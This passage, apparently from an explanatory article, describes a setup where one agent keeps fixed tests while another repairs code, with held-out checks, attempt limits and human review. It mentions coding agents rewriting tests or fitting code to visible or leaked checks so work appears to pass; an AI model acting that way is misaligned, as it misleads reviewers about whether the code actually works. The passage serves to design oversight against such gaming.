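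*ExecCritic* (2026) proposes giving the tests to a separate agent and keeping them fixed while another agent repairs the code. The repairing agent then can't rewrite a test, but it can still fit the code to it. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish checks that influence the repair from those saved for the end. The shop could let its agent test its code on ten example customers and hold back fifty others whose totals an accountant has confirmed.

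It also needs a limit on attempts. If the code still fails after, say, three repairs, a person should compare the code and the test with the request. The record that goes to the reviewer should include the number of attempts. If the final check fails and the shop sends the details back to the agent, the agent can fit its repair to those fifty customers, so the next final check needs different ones.
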